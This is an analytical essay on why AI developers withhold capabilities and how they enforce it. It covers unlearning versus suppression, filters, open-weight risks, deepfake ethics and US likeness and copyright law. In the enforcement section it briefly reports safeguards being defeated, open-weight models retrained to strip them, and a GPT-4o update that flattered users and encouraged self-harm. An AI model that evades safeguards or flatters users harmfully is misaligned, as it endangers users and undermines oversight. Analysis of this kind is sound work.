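# Why an AI model's capabilities are withheld, and what each reason demands of enforcement

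## What it means to withhold a capability, and three questions about enforcement

A company withholds a capability when it takes deliberate steps to stop users from getting a certain kind of text, image, sound or video from its generative AI model. It may keep certain material out of the training data, train the finished model to decline some requests, or add software that blocks them.

Suppose AI systems refuse requests from four users. The first asks an image generator for a realistic picture of a well-known actor, identified by name, holding a can of beer. The second asks a chatbot for the full text of chapter three of a novel still in copyright. The third asks for a short story with an explicit sex scene between two adults. The fourth asks which changes would make a virus spread more easily from person to person. The refusals look much alike to the users, each with a sentence or two of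 apology and perhaps an offer to help with something else.

These capabilities are withheld on four grounds, or moral reasons, that have little in common: consent, property, decency and catastrophic hazard. The actor has not agreed to appear in the picture. The novelist, or her publisher, owns the chapter. Nobody owns the sex scene and no real person appears in it, so the objection has to come from people who find such material indecent, who may be neither its writer nor its reader. The virus could kill a great many people who had no part in the conversation. The actor could remove the objection to the beer picture by signing a release, but it is hard to think of anyone whose consent would remove the objection to the virus.

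Developers already separate some of these reasons in their own rules. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists separate rules for information hazards, erotica, creators' rights and privacy, and the rules differ in strictness. The only outright ban is on sexual content involving minors, and it applies even when the user supplies the text and just wants it reworked. The model may rework hazardous information that a user supplies but may not write it itself. Erotica is acceptable in some contexts.

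### Where a developer can intervene

A developer's first opportunity to withhold a capability is in choosing the training data. A large language model learns from trillions of words and word fragments, and it cannot learn directly from text the developer leaves out. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in this first phase of training, and that this knowledge is hard to remove later. That is the argument for acting early, though the results of filtering vary a good deal by subject. Mistakes at this stage are also hard to correct, because a developer may not discover that a filter failed until the end of a long training run, and then have to start over.

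Once the model exists, the developer can change the model itself, usually through further training that steers it away from the unwanted output. With image and video models, the developer can use concept erasure, which alters the model so that it no longer produces a chosen person, style or kind of content.

The developer can instead leave the model unchanged and put filters around it. An input filter checks the user's request before the model receives it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a filter that catches a request for the chemical formula for smallpox. An output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Many of these filters are also AI models, with their own error rates. A simpler method is the system prompt, which is text the developer adds to every conversation. It can steer the model away from unwanted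 answers, but only some of the time.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can also control who uses it. It can ask for identification, watch for misuse, close accounts, or let a small group in before the general public. It can offer verified access, which reserves a risky capability for users whose identity and purpose it has checked.

Most large companies use several of these at once, because single layers of protection fail. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the model's own behaviour as one layer, alongside monitoring and the enforcement of usage policies. According to a late-2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts.

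All of this assumes that the developer controls the model. The developer of an open-weight model does not, because anyone can download the parameters (the numbers set during training), alter them and run the result on their own machine.

The filters are the easiest safeguard to remove, because they are separate programs that anyone running the model at home can leave out. The developer also loses control over access, since it has no accounts to close and cannot see what anyone asks. A model that declines certain requests will still decline them after the download, but its new owner can retrain it. Casper and colleagues report that people have retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They think enough retraining on enough data will undo any safeguard, so developers can at best hope to make the job laborious.

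No one can recall an open-weight model after its release, either. In April 2025, OpenAI went back to the previous version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, one of its open-weight models, for which Casper and colleagues counted more than three million downloads a month.

An omission from the training data survives the download, up to a point. The model has no refusal to remove, so a user who wants the missing knowledge has to find the material and either train the model on it or supply it with each request. Open-weight models also affect restrictions on closed ones. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail the frontier by six to twelve months, so a capability that one company guards with filters and account checks may be available within a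 year in a model that has neither.

### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues, a large group of computer scientists and legal scholars, distinguish removal from suppression. Treating the two as one often causes confusion. Removal means keeping material out of the training data, or retraining without it, so that it never shapes the model. Suppression leaves the model's knowledge in place and makes certain outputs less likely, or blocks them before they reach the user.

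The distinction comes from machine unlearning, a research field that began around 2016 with a fairly narrow problem. European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have companies delete their personal data. Deleting a record from a database is easy, but it is much less clear what to do about a model that has already learned from the record, because its effect is spread over the parameters in a way that nobody can trace and cut out. The straightforward remedy is to delete the record from the dataset and train a new model from scratch. Researchers call this the gold standard, but it is often prohibitively expensive. Some cheaper methods organise the original training so that only part of it needs repeating. Others adjust the existing parameters and come with a proof that, under certain assumptions, the result is probably close to what retraining would have given. Few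 of these methods carry over to today's generative models.

When researchers applied unlearning to generative AI, they also began to use it to try to control what a model produces. Removal is poorly suited to this because it needs a target in the dataset. A particular picture of Spiderman is such a target, and so is a particular paper on designing novel viruses. But Spiderman in general and "how to synthesize a toxic molecule" are not items that anyone can delete. A model puts these together from patterns across many items, most of them harmless. Bogen and colleagues call this latent information. Of the four requests, the one for the novel is the closest to something removal could handle, although stray copies and long quotations would have to go too. The one for the virus is probably the furthest, since so much of the relevant knowledge is ordinary biology.

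Suppression works better for general ideas, but it leaves them in the system and may even require them to be there. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to detect Spiderman, and its makers would most likely build it from pictures of him. A company could therefore remove the character entirely from its model and still keep a representation of him in the filter.

From this Bogen and colleagues derive five mismatches between what people ask of unlearning and what it does.

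1. Suppression does not replace removal. The information may still be in the parameters and may still influence the model's answers. If a statute orders a company to take someone's data out of its training set, a filter on the output will probably not satisfy it.
2. Removal does not guarantee suppression. The training data of CommonCanvas, an image generator, contained only images under Creative Commons licences and no unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse. It can produce a recognisable Mickey anyway, because the data included people's own photographs of him, from places such as Disney World.
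3. A model is not the same thing as its outputs. Researchers mostly judge unlearning by prompting the model and looking at the answers, which is weak evidence about what the parameters still hold. And a user can bring missing facts back in the prompt: given a woman's address and age, a model that never trained on her data may infer something about her health from what it learned about people like her.
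4. Outputs are not the same thing as the uses people make of them. A chatbot might explain a single innocuous chemical reaction to someone who already has the rest of a recipe for a toxic molecule. No change to the model can anticipate that.
5. Unlearning has side effects, and developers cannot reliably predict them. Making a model unlearn whatever looks too much like Mickey Mouse may cost it other cartoon mice. To take out everything from which one could derive the formula of a toxic molecule, a developer would have to take out high-school chemistry.

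These arguments about guarantees are hard to fault, but they do not measure how much a given method slows down a given user, which is often what one wants to know. Bogen and colleagues do cite one discouraging experiment. After researchers made a model unlearn hazardous biology, further training on unrelated, harmless material brought the capability back. They accept that unlearning can be somewhat useful, and they advise judges and regulators to ask whether a developer took reasonable steps, without insisting on perfect results.

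That advice is easier to accept for a copyrighted character than for a virus. If a model produces an infringing image of Mickey Mouse, a court can award damages afterwards. Bogen and colleagues do not rank the harms this way, but they insist that researchers assess each method against a specific body of law, because general claims about unlearning are likely to be wrong. Their treatment of privacy shows why. Hiding a person's data from users may do nothing to address her complaint that a company used it without her agreement, and deleting her records may do nothing to address a complaint about what users can see.

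### Robustness, collateral loss and waiver

Whoever withholds a capability, for whatever reason, has to decide how hard the restriction must be to defeat, how much harmless use it may block, and who, if anyone, may lift it.

Robustness is the effort, skill and money it takes to defeat a restriction. A filter that looks for an actor's name will stop a casual user but may not stop someone who describes her most famous role instead. Retraining an open-weight model to remove a restriction takes some know-how and suitable hardware. Calling a restriction robust is therefore not very informative without saying against whom and for how long.

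Collateral loss is the legitimate use that a restriction blocks or degrades along with its target. Part of it consists of false positives, harmless requests that a safeguard wrongly blocks, such as a nurse's question about how a virus spreads on a ward. Other losses are harder to see because the user gets no refusal. If unlearning has damaged a model's knowledge of chemistry, for example, the model gives worse answers. Collateral loss tends to rise with robustness, at least for a given technique. Bogen and colleagues note the extreme case, in which a developer makes unlearning effective by removing so much that the model can no longer produce anything useful.

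Waiver is an act by which someone entitled to lift a restriction lifts it for a given use or user. The entitlement is the most important part of this definition, and Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918), an American legal theorist, gives the clearest account of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* sets out his scheme, which divides rights into four elements. Two concern conduct. A person has a claim when somebody else owes her a duty, and a privilege to do something when she has no duty to refrain from it. The other two concern changes to such relations. A person has a power when she can alter her own or another's claims, privileges and so on, and an immunity when others cannot alter hers.

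A neighbour who invites you in is exercising a power. Until then, she had a claim that you stay off her property and you had a duty to do so. The invitation ends that duty and gives you a privilege to enter. An actor who signs a release for the beer picture does the same. But the person who holds a power need not be the person the duty protects. A ship's captain who orders a midshipman to scrub the deck uses a power to create a duty, and an admiral has a further power to relieve the captain of command. Any restriction on an AI model therefore raises the question of whether the power to lift it lies with the person protected, a public official, the developer, or nobody.

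Philosophers disagree about how much this kind of control matters to having a right. Will theorists hold that the function of a right is to give its holder control over someone else's duty, so a right without that control is hardly a right. Interest theorists hold that a right serves its holder's interests, so they accept rights that the holder cannot give up. The actor's control over her face fits either theory. If the people whom a new virus would endanger have a right against its creation, that right fits the interest theory more easily, because no one of them could release a virologist from the duty on behalf of the rest.

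The power to lift a restriction is also separate from the ability to get around it. A user who tricks an image generator into drawing the actor has defeated the filter, but she still has a claim against him. And even if she signs a release, the filter will keep blocking her name if the developer has built no way to record her agreement.

OpenAI's Model Spec has a comparable structure, though it is company policy and not law. It separates defaults, which users or developers can override, from hard rules, which they cannot. A user who asks the model to make fun of him can expect it to comply, despite a default against abuse. The model should refuse to help build a bomb, no matter who asks. In Hohfeld's terms, users have a power over some defaults but none over the hard rules. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also has a small set of "hard constraints" for especially high-stakes behaviour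 and relies on broader principles for most of the rest.

### Three ways of protecting an entitlement

Hohfeld's scheme lets us say who holds a power, but not who ought to hold it or on what terms others may act without the holder's agreement. Calabresi and Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972) gave American lawyers their standard way of discussing these questions. They observe that whenever interests conflict, the state has to favour one side. For example, it can entitle people to make noise or entitle their neighbours to silence. It then has to choose how to protect that entitlement.

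Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it from its holder at a price the holder accepts. A homeowner, for example, can refuse an offer of twice the market value.

Under a liability rule, anyone may take the entitlement by paying a price that a public body sets. Traffic accidents are the everyday example, as Kennedy and Fisher (2006) explain in *Introduction to Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed*. A pedestrian is entitled to bodily integrity. A driver who negligently hits her overrides that entitlement and pays damages in an amount set by the court, even if she would have demanded ten times as much to agree to the injury beforehand.

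An inalienability rule forbids the transfer even between willing parties. A voter may not sell her vote, however good the offer.

The three rules differ in how they treat the holder's power to waive. A property rule grants that power, a liability rule lets others act without a waiver if they pay, and an inalienability rule denies the holder the power altogether.

Much of the later debate concerns the choice between property rules and liability rules. In Kennedy and Fisher's summary, property rules work well when the parties can bargain cheaply, and liability rules may do better when there are so many parties that a few can hold out and block a deal. The economist A. Mitchell Polinsky objected that a liability rule depends on an official's estimate of the harm. If the price is too low, people will take and pay too often, and if it is too high, too seldom. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell answered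 that for harms such as pollution, it is enough for the price to match the average harm. For possessions they preferred property rules, partly because under a liability rule A could seize B's car and pay for it, and B could then seize it back.

Kennedy and Fisher list different reasons for inalienability. The state may know better than the parties what is good for them, or people may want protection from their own momentary temptations. A bargain that suits both sides may also offend third parties, an effect that Calabresi and Melamed call a moralism. The decency objection to the sex scene is of this last kind, since the person who asked for the story is content to receive it.

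Calabresi and Melamed give a reason to doubt that each ground for withholding a capability has its own rule, because most entitlements are mixed. Suppose a man named Taney owns a house. If his neighbour Marshall wants it, a property rule applies and Marshall has to pay Taney's price. If the government takes it for a public purpose, by eminent domain, a liability rule applies and Taney gets what officials think the house is worth. If Taney is drunk or incompetent, he cannot sell it at all. The house is the same in all three cases. An actor's face may well be similar. She can license it to a brewery, but a contract she signed while too ill to understand it should probably count for no more than one Taney signed while drunk.

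## Consent: the person depicted should decide

The actor in the beer picture could have several complaints. She has lost a fee if a brewery prints it, and people who take it for a photograph now believe something false about her. Those who think consent should decide the matter also think she is wronged simply because somebody placed her, without asking, in a scene that never happened. They would think so even if the picture were clearly labeled and earned nobody any money.

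Such a picture is a deepfake, a realistic but fabricated image, video or recording of a real person, usually made with machine learning. Lawmakers tend to call it a digital replica.

### Wrongs without deception or loss

In *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* (2021), Adrienne de Ruiter judges a deepfake by whether the person it shows would object, whether it deceives viewers, and what its maker intended. She considers deepfakes morally suspect but not wrong in themselves, since an actor may be glad to let a studio make her look younger. In her view, the distinctive wrong of the bad ones is that they use a person's face or voice to portray them in a way they would not accept. She thinks protection against this should count as a fundamental moral right because our faces and voices are so closely tied to our identity.

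The problem is that people object to many depictions of themselves. Most politicians would rather not appear in an impressionist's sketch, but few of us think the sketch wrongs them. De Ruiter's other two tests help, because the sketch deceives nobody and its maker wants to comment on a public figure. But anyone who relies on those tests no longer holds that a person's unwillingness is enough by itself to make a depiction wrong.

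Rini and Cohen (2022) describe three injuries. Virtual domination occurs when someone invades a person's autonomy by making a likeness of her do as he pleases. Illocutionary wronging occurs when a deepfake forces its target to say things she would rather not say. For example, a teacher whose pupils circulate a fake sex tape may have to tell her head of department that the body in it isn't hers. Panoptic gaslighting, which is still mostly a prediction, would use many altered recordings of one person's life to wear away her trust in her own memory. The last two injuries depend on somebody believing the recording, or at least wondering about it, so a clear label would prevent them but not virtual domination.

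This matters because the harms of deception may shrink. *Conceptual and moral ambiguities of deepfakes* points out that photographic trickery is not new and that people had reason to doubt pictures long before the camera. If viewers go back to doubting pictures, fakes will fool fewer people. That is a fair reply to fears that people will no longer be able to tell what is true, but it does little for the teacher, whose pupils may already know that the tape is fake.

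James Ravi Kirkpatrick argues in *Deepfakes at face value* (2026) that accounts based on harm cannot explain how a harmless deepfake could be wrong. He proposes that we have a legitimate interest in authority over how others may use our image, and that a deepfake can usurp this authority without doing any damage. Similarly, a neighbour who swims in your pool without permission while you are on holiday is trespassing even if they leave it spotless, because the pool was yours to share or refuse. But authority over an image has less obvious boundaries than a pool. People have always been free to describe, draw and tell stories about each other, so Kirkpatrick's argument needs to limit this authority so that it doesn't cover most of what novelists and cartoonists do.

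The hardest case is a deepfake that only its maker ever sees. The philosopher Carl Öhman named this case "the pervert's dilemma" in 2020. Most people condemn a man who makes a pornographic deepfake of a woman he knows, even if he keeps it on his own computer, but they condemn him much less, or not at all, for imagining the same scene. Yet both acts use her appearance without her consent, and she never encounters the result of either. So we have to revise one of these judgements or find a difference between the acts that justifies them.

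Unlike a daydream, a file can leak. That gives the man a reason to be careful, but it does not explain why making the file wrongs her if it never gets out. Öhman argues that the two acts are no different in isolation, but that deepfake pornography as a social practice is overwhelmingly about women and helps to keep them in a subordinate position, whereas private fantasy does not play the same part. This seems a plausible account of what is wrong with the practice, but it misses the woman's own complaint, which is about what he did with her. A man in her position would presumably object too.

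Claire Benn, in *Deepfakes, Pornography, and Consent*, tries to explain that personal objection. She argues that making a sexual image of someone requires its own consent, separate from any consent to the acts in it. Two people who agree to have sex have not thereby agreed to be filmed. A deepfake can therefore lack the required consent even though no sex took place. A fantasy needs no such consent because it produces no image. The argument applies to a deepfake only if it is an image of the person depicted, and Benn holds that it is, in at least one sense, if its maker worked from that person's photograph.

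This seems the best answer to Öhman, though it fits face-swapping better than it fits current image generators. A user may type an actor's name without uploading anything, and the model draws on what it learned from thousands of pictures. The result is recognisably her, but it is harder to identify the photograph somebody used.

### From bruised feelings to publicity value

American law on the use of a person's likeness began with something close to the moral complaint. In 1902 New York's highest court heard the case of Abigail Roberson, a teenager who said a flour company had humiliated her by printing her portrait on some 25,000 posters without asking her. The court found that she had no right to sue, but after a public outcry the state legislature created one the next year for uses in advertising and trade.

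Half a century later, *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps Chewing Gum* (1953) dealt with a complaint about money. Baseball players had given Haelan the exclusive right to sell gum with their photographs, and Topps had then signed up some of the same players. Topps argued that the players had only agreed not to sue Haelan for invading their privacy, which gave Haelan no right to enforce against anyone else. Judge Jerome Frank held that a man also has a right in the publicity value of his photograph, which he called the right of publicity, and that he can grant it exclusively to one company. Frank observed that many prominent people are not hurt by seeing their faces in advertisements and would feel deprived if advertisers stopped paying to show them.

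The Supreme Court has decided only one case on the right of publicity. Hugo Zacchini performed an act at county fairs in which he was shot out of a cannon, which took about fifteen seconds. He was willing to be watched by people who bought tickets, but an Ohio television station filmed the whole act after he had asked its reporter not to, and showed it on the evening news. In *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* (1977), the court held by five votes to four that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and the press, did not shield the station. The majority compared the right of publicity to patent and copyright law, which reward people for their effort.

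A right in the value of one's identity can become quite broad. Samsung ran an advertisement showing a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery beside a game board, an obvious joke about Vanna White, who turned the letters on the television show *Wheel of Fortune*. In *White v. Samsung* (1992), a federal appeals court in California accepted that the robot was not her likeness under the state's statute, but let her sue under judge-made law because the advertisement evoked her identity. When the court refused to rehear the case in 1993, Judge Alex Kozinski wrote a dissent that people still quote. He thought his colleagues had given celebrities control over anything that reminds the public of them, and he warned that too much intellectual property is as harmful as too little, because every creator builds on earlier work. An image generator that had to follow the rule in *White* would need to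 recognise allusions to people as well as their faces.

California's Supreme Court looked for a limit in *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup* (2001). Saderup sold prints and T-shirts of his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges, a comedy trio. The court adapted the transformative-use test from copyright law, asking whether the celebrities' likeness was raw material for a new work or the substance of what he was selling. Saderup lost because he had drawn the Stooges skilfully but more or less as they were. The court suggested that Andy Warhol's portraits of celebrities might well pass. The test is awkward for digital replicas, whose whole purpose is to look and sound like the person. A realistic fake speech by a senator may be biting satire even though nearly all its invention is in the words rather than the face.

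### Two roots and their remedies

The right of publicity therefore has two roots, dignity and commercial value, and they call for different remedies. Roberson wanted the posters gone and compensation for her distress. A fair licence fee offered afterwards would not have addressed her complaint. Zacchini wanted to be paid, and a court could roughly make up his loss by awarding him the value of the performance.

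In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, a liability rule is enough to protect commercial value, since a court can set the price. Protecting dignity requires at least a property rule, so that the person can refuse any price. The commercial justification also does very little for people who are not famous. A court that measured the teacher's loss by the market value of her face would award her almost nothing. But the commercial justification more easily explains why the right should pass to heirs, since a dead singer's voice still sells records and she no longer has feelings to hurt.

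Most states now recognise a right of publicity, as the free-speech group Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression notes in *The NO FAKES Act is a real threat to free expression*. They have traditionally confined it to overtly commercial uses such as advertisements and merchandise. A fake sex tape posted out of spite usually isn't a commercial use of this kind.

### Laws that reach tools and platforms

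Cheap generative AI led legislators to target more than the people who make or publish fakes. Tennessee, which has a large music industry, acted first. Its Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act of 2024 gives people a right in their voice as well as their appearance. It also applies to anyone who makes available a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's likeness or voice, knowing that the person has not authorised it. Record labels can enforce the rights of artists they have under contract. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) describes this provision as a model for the later federal bill.

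The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law of May 2025, comes almost entirely from the dignity root. Senator Ted Cruz first tried to pass it in the previous Congress, but Senator Cory Booker objected, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz’s Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake ‘Revenge Porn’ Blocked*. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fabrications. Platforms that host users' material must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Publishing a fabricated image of an adult is a crime only if the publisher intended or caused harm. The removal duty depends only on the lack of consent, so it is closer to Benn and Kirkpatrick's view.

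That duty took effect in May 2026, months after users of the chatbot Grok had posted large numbers of sexualised edits of real women's photographs on the social network X. Its main virtue is speed, but the Act gives uploaders no procedure for contesting a removal, and its critics expect people to misuse it. However, it covers a narrow class of images, few of which have much to do with public debate.

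### The NO FAKES Act

The Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe (NO FAKES) Act would go much further. *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, a commentary by the law firm Manatt, counts four versions in about three years, beginning with a discussion draft in 2023. Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, introduced the current version, S. 4591, with several colleagues in May 2026. The details below come from Coons's substitute text, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026).

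The bill would give every individual, famous or not, a property right to authorise digital replicas of their voice and appearance. A digital replica must be newly created, computer-generated and highly realistic, and the person must be readily identifiable, so Samsung's robot would not qualify. The definition also covers a real recording if someone has materially altered the fundamental character of the performance. People could license the right but not sell it outright while alive. It could last for up to 70 years after death.

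Two kinds of conduct would create liability. The first is making an unauthorised replica available to the public. Neither a disclaimer nor a label disclosing that AI made the replica would be a defence, which is consistent with the view of those philosophers who think a fake can wrong someone without deceiving anyone. The bill differs from their view on private images. A man who makes a deepfake and shows it to nobody has not made it available to the public, so Öhman's dilemma would remain a moral problem rather than a matter of federal law.

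The second kind of conduct is distributing a tool that is primarily designed to produce unauthorised replicas of a specifically identified person, that has little other commercial use, or that its distributor knowingly promotes for that purpose. A small add-on file that trains an image model to draw one particular actress would probably qualify. A general-purpose image generator would not, and the bill expressly protects its developer from liability for replicas that users publish. An app that undresses whoever appears in an uploaded photograph fits the wording less easily than the add-on file because it is not aimed at anyone in particular, but a user who posted the result would still be liable.

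OpenAI could therefore let its users make the beer picture without breaking this law. If it refuses, the refusal is its own policy.

The exceptions cover news, public affairs and sports broadcasts in which the replica is relevant to the subject. They also cover documentary, historical and biographical portrayals, unless the replica creates a false impression that the person really took part. Fleeting uses are exempt, as are replicas used "consistent with the public interest in bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody". None of these exceptions applies to sexually explicit replicas. Separate exclusions protect many libraries and non-profit educational institutions.

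A platform would avoid liability by acting on complaints. Once it receives a valid notice, it must remove the replica as soon as is technologically and practically feasible, though the bill sets no deadline in hours. Platforms that mainly host users' uploads must also remove later copies that match the replica's digital fingerprint, a code that identifies a specific file or recording. The uploader can send a counter-notice, signed in person before a notary, that accepts the jurisdiction of a federal court. The platform may then restore the material after at least 14 days, but it must remove it again if the complainant sues.

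An individual who published an unauthorised replica would owe $5,000 per work, and a company that is not an online service would owe $25,000. An online service would owe the same amount per work as such a company if it had made a good-faith effort to meet its duties. Otherwise it would owe $5,000 for every copy or display, up to $750,000 per work. The injured person could instead claim her actual losses plus the defendant's profits, if that came to more. She could also seek an injunction, and punitive damages if the defendant acted knowingly or maliciously. The bill thus includes remedies from both roots, with flat sums for people whose faces have no market value and the defendant's profits for people whose faces do.

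The Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June 2026, and the official record of the U.S. Senate's *Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act of 2026* (2026) shows that it went to the full Senate six days later. On 30 September Blackburn asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Cruz did, so the bill did not pass. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which draws on reporting by Politico, notes that Cruz had voted for the bill in committee. It also describes a long quarrel between the two senators over whether Congress should stop states from making their own AI laws, which may have contributed to his objection.

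### Satire first, judgement later

Cruz cited freedom of speech. He asked whether the law might cover the AI videos that President Trump shares, or the satire of *The Onion*. Civil liberties groups had been making a similar argument for months. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, joined the American Civil Liberties Union, FIRE and others in a letter opposing the bill. They predict that platforms will remove material before checking whether complaints are valid, which would give anyone who dislikes a lawful video a "heckler's veto" over it.

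The argument concerns the incentives the bill gives platforms. Suppose a platform receives a complaint about a fake speech by a governor, and the uploader calls it satire. The bill gives the uploader no claim against the platform for removing the clip, but the platform pays if it keeps the clip and a court later decides that it was not satire. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites an industry group's estimate that about 1,300 uploads could expose a single service to roughly $1 billion at the maximum penalty. For a platform that had tried in good faith to comply, the same uploads would cost $32.5 million, still much more than it stands to gain from keeping them. The trade group NetChoice objects to this imbalance in particular, because it pushes a nervous company towards removing whatever anyone complains about.

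The critics do overstate parts of their case. Cato describes a duty to filter all present and future content for replicas, but the fingerprint rule covers matching copies of a specific work that people upload after a notice. FIRE, writing about the 2025 version, imagined a fourth-grade teacher facing thousands of dollars in damages for an AI video of Ronald Reagan. The 2026 text would probably protect her because it excludes non-profit schools and their employees. EFF complains that a platform's judgement gets no protection, but under the text a platform that reasonably believes a clip is not a digital replica would owe only actual damages. This does not help with the governor's speech, because everyone agrees that it is a replica and the dispute is over whether it is satire.

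The sponsors reply that the exceptions already protect such speech. Coons called the bill a "real compromise", according to Roll Call, and Blackburn has described its targets as scams that would clearly be illegal offline. They also added the counter-notice this year, expressly to protect free speech, according to *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn. Anyone who sends a knowingly false notice, or sends one without considering in good faith whether an exception applies, would owe at least $25,000. YouTube and TikTok, which would have to carry out many of the removals, support the bill.

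These are real safeguards, but most of them work slowly. If the platform removes the fake speech ten days before an election, it can't restore it until after the vote. The complainant can sign a notice electronically, while the satirist has to find a notary, give his address and accept a lawsuit. He may also be unable to stay anonymous, because the complainant can get a subpoena for his identity from a court clerk without a judge reviewing the claim. The concern about politics is plausible too. Cato reports that Senator Peter Welch, one of the bill's sponsors, argued in committee that the country needed it to stop an AI-made advertisement attacking a member of Congress from his state, because the advertisement "was not satire". He may be right about the advertisement, but an attack on a politician during a campaign is the kind of speech that courts protect most strongly, and the bill would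 let the politician have it removed before any court had considered it.

### What consent asks of a restriction

To let the person depicted decide, a developer has to restrict images person by person and needs some way to find out what each person wants. Withholding a type of picture cannot do this. A realistic image of a woman holding a beer, for example, is objectionable only if it depicts a real woman who has not agreed to it.

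This is feasible for actors and politicians, whose names and faces a filter can learn. It is much harder for the teacher. No list of protected people includes her, and a pupil making a fake will upload her photograph without typing her name. A developer could make the model refuse to undress or sexualise anyone in an uploaded photograph, which would protect her without recognising her. For milder fakes, she will mostly have to rely on correction afterwards. Speed then matters a lot, because the wrong continues while the picture is up and people keep copying it.

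The person depicted cannot decide every case. A governor who could veto every realistic image of himself would control much of what others say about him, and neither de Ruiter's account nor Kirkpatrick's requires giving him that power. A blanket refusal to depict politicians is simple to build and would stop many deceptive fakes, but it would also stop satire. A developer who wants to allow commentary and news has to judge what a picture is for, often from a one-line request.

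## Property: the owner of a work should decide

When a chatbot refuses to print a chapter of a novel, the reason is that the chapter belongs to someone and the user has neither paid for it nor asked permission. The novelist or her publisher can object on those grounds even though printing the chapter wouldn't misuse anyone's likeness or damage anyone's reputation, and even though the novelist may be glad to have another reader.

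Copyright gives the author of an original work the exclusive right to copy it and to make derivative works, such as translations and films. She can sell or license that right. Defenders of copyright have long given two reasons for it, but neither supports a right over everything a model might learn from her book.

### Reward and incentive

The older argument is about labour. John Locke held that people own their labour, and so come to own what they mix it with, provided they leave "enough, and as good" for others. A novelist who spent four years on a book seems an even better case than Locke's farmer, because her ownership takes no land from anybody. Judges still talk this way. In a 2025 ruling against the picture agency Getty Images, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith said the scheme of copyright is "to reward authors for their creative efforts" (quoted by the law firm Wiggin, 2025).

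The other argument is about incentives. A novel takes years to write and costs almost nothing to copy. If anyone could sell copies from the day of publication, competition would push the price down to the cost of printing, and the novelist would never be paid for her years of work. The public accepts the author's control because it wants the book. Similarly, the US Constitution lets Congress give authors exclusive rights "for limited Times" to promote progress.

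If copyright exists to encourage authors to write, it should last only as long as that requires. Congress added twenty years to copyright in 1998, so it now generally lasts for the author's life plus seventy years. When the Supreme Court upheld the extension in *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003), Justice Stephen Breyer calculated in dissent that a 1% chance of earning $100 a year for twenty years, starting 75 years from now, is worth less than seven cents today. Time limits are harder to justify under the labour argument, since nobody's claim to a house expires. Locke still suggested in 1694 that an author's property should end 50 or 70 years after the author's death or the first printing.

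Both arguments also leave ideas free for anyone to use. The novelist laboured over her sentences, but she did not invent the plot in which an orphan turns out to have a rich uncle, and there would be fewer novels if somebody owned that plot. American courts have distinguished ideas from their expression since at least *Baker v. Selden* (1879), in which the Supreme Court held that the author of a book explaining a bookkeeping system had no exclusive right to the system.

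The last limit is fair use, an American defence that permits some copying without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. A reviewer who quotes a paragraph adds her own labour and rarely costs the author a sale unless the review is harsh. Parody is similar. Few authors would license a hostile parody, so parodists could rarely get permission by paying for it.

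The novelist therefore has no right to stop a user from getting a summary of chapter three, a parody of it, or a chapter of Jane Austen. A restriction that followed copyright exactly would block the text of chapter three but allow these requests.

### Limits that resist automation

A computer can easily check whether an answer repeats five hundred words of a book. But copyright also covers close imitation, which courts judge by asking whether two works are "substantially similar" in their expression. In *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930), Judge Learned Hand wrote of the line between idea and expression that "Nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can." Bogen and colleagues reach much the same conclusion about software. The usual legal tests are subjective, and whether copying a feature such as a colour scheme matters may depend on the work it is copied from, so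 a technique that suppresses imitations of one picture of Mickey Mouse may miss imitations of another.

Fair use is harder to judge, because it can depend on facts outside both works. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court considered a silkscreen portrait of the musician Prince that Warhol had based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. It held that the purpose of licensing the portrait to a magazine did not favour fair use, since Goldsmith licensed her photographs to magazines too. It expressed no opinion on displaying the same picture in a museum. A chatbot's operator usually has only the prompt to go on, and a teacher who wants two pages for a class may type the same words as a website owner who wants them to attract readers.

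Style is simpler in law because copyright does not protect it. Anyone may write a lighthouse story in the manner of a living novelist, as long as they do not copy her sentences, plots or characters too closely. Developers sometimes refuse such requests anyway, as OpenAI did when it built its image generator DALL-E 3 to decline requests for pictures in the style of a living artist. An illustrator who took twenty years to develop her style may well feel robbed by imitations, and the labour argument appears to support her claim, but it would also have let the first Impressionist charge the others for painting in that style. If property is the only reason for such a refusal, everything it blocks is collateral loss.

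### Mickey Mouse from visitors' photographs

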